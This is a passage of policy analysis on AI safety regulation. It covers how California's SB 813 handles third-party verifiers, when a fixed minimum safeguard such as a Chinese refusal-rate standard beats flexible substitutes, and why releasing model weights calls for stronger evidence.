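SB 813 discourages lenient verification partly by offering developers less for being certified. No developer has to hire a verifier, and in a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A certificate is therefore worth less than under Ball's plan, even if the verifier was honest. The law also forbids verifiers to accept payment that depends on the result, and requires the agency to create procedures for suspending those with conflicts of interest or poor standards. Verifiers still face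 some pressure to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes one assessment can hire someone else for the next. The agency could assign verifiers at random, but an innovator would then be unable to choose one that understands its method.

An earlier version of the bill might have done more to encourage better safeguards, because it included advanced standards that the enacted law lacks. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a new state commission would have written both minimum standards and advanced ones, for systems that substantially exceed the minimum and reflect emerging best practices. A developer could have earned official recognition for an unusually good safeguard.

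### When a fixed minimum is better

Developers are most likely to ask to replace a safeguard when it is expensive or annoys customers, whether or not they have found a better one. They also choose what evidence to submit. In the earlier example, a substitute at the edge of the permitted margin would have a 2.5% chance of passing one test. A developer that ran five separate tests and reported only the best would raise that chance to about 12%. Regulators can counter this by making developers register their tests in advance and report every result, but they would still have to check that developers had complied.

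A fixed minimum leaves less to argue about. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires a bank of at least 500 questions a model should refuse and another 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. An auditor can check those numbers without being an expert on the model's design, and a developer cannot argue its way out of meeting them. Hadfield and Clark caution that nobody knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of AI systems.

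Such a rule counts refusals, so it could fail a model trained on reduced data, but the developer could also train the model to refuse at little cost. The minimum would then stop the developer from dropping refusals but still let it try reduced data. Strict rules are easiest to defend for measures like refusal training, which are cheap, well understood and compatible with other safeguards. They are harder to defend for an expensive filter that blocks medical researchers, especially if a substitute has performed well in trials.

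Developers should also need more proof for changes that are harder to undo. If a company runs its model on its own computers, it can switch a filter back on within an hour of finding a problem. But it cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, so a regulator has good reason to demand much stronger evidence before the release.
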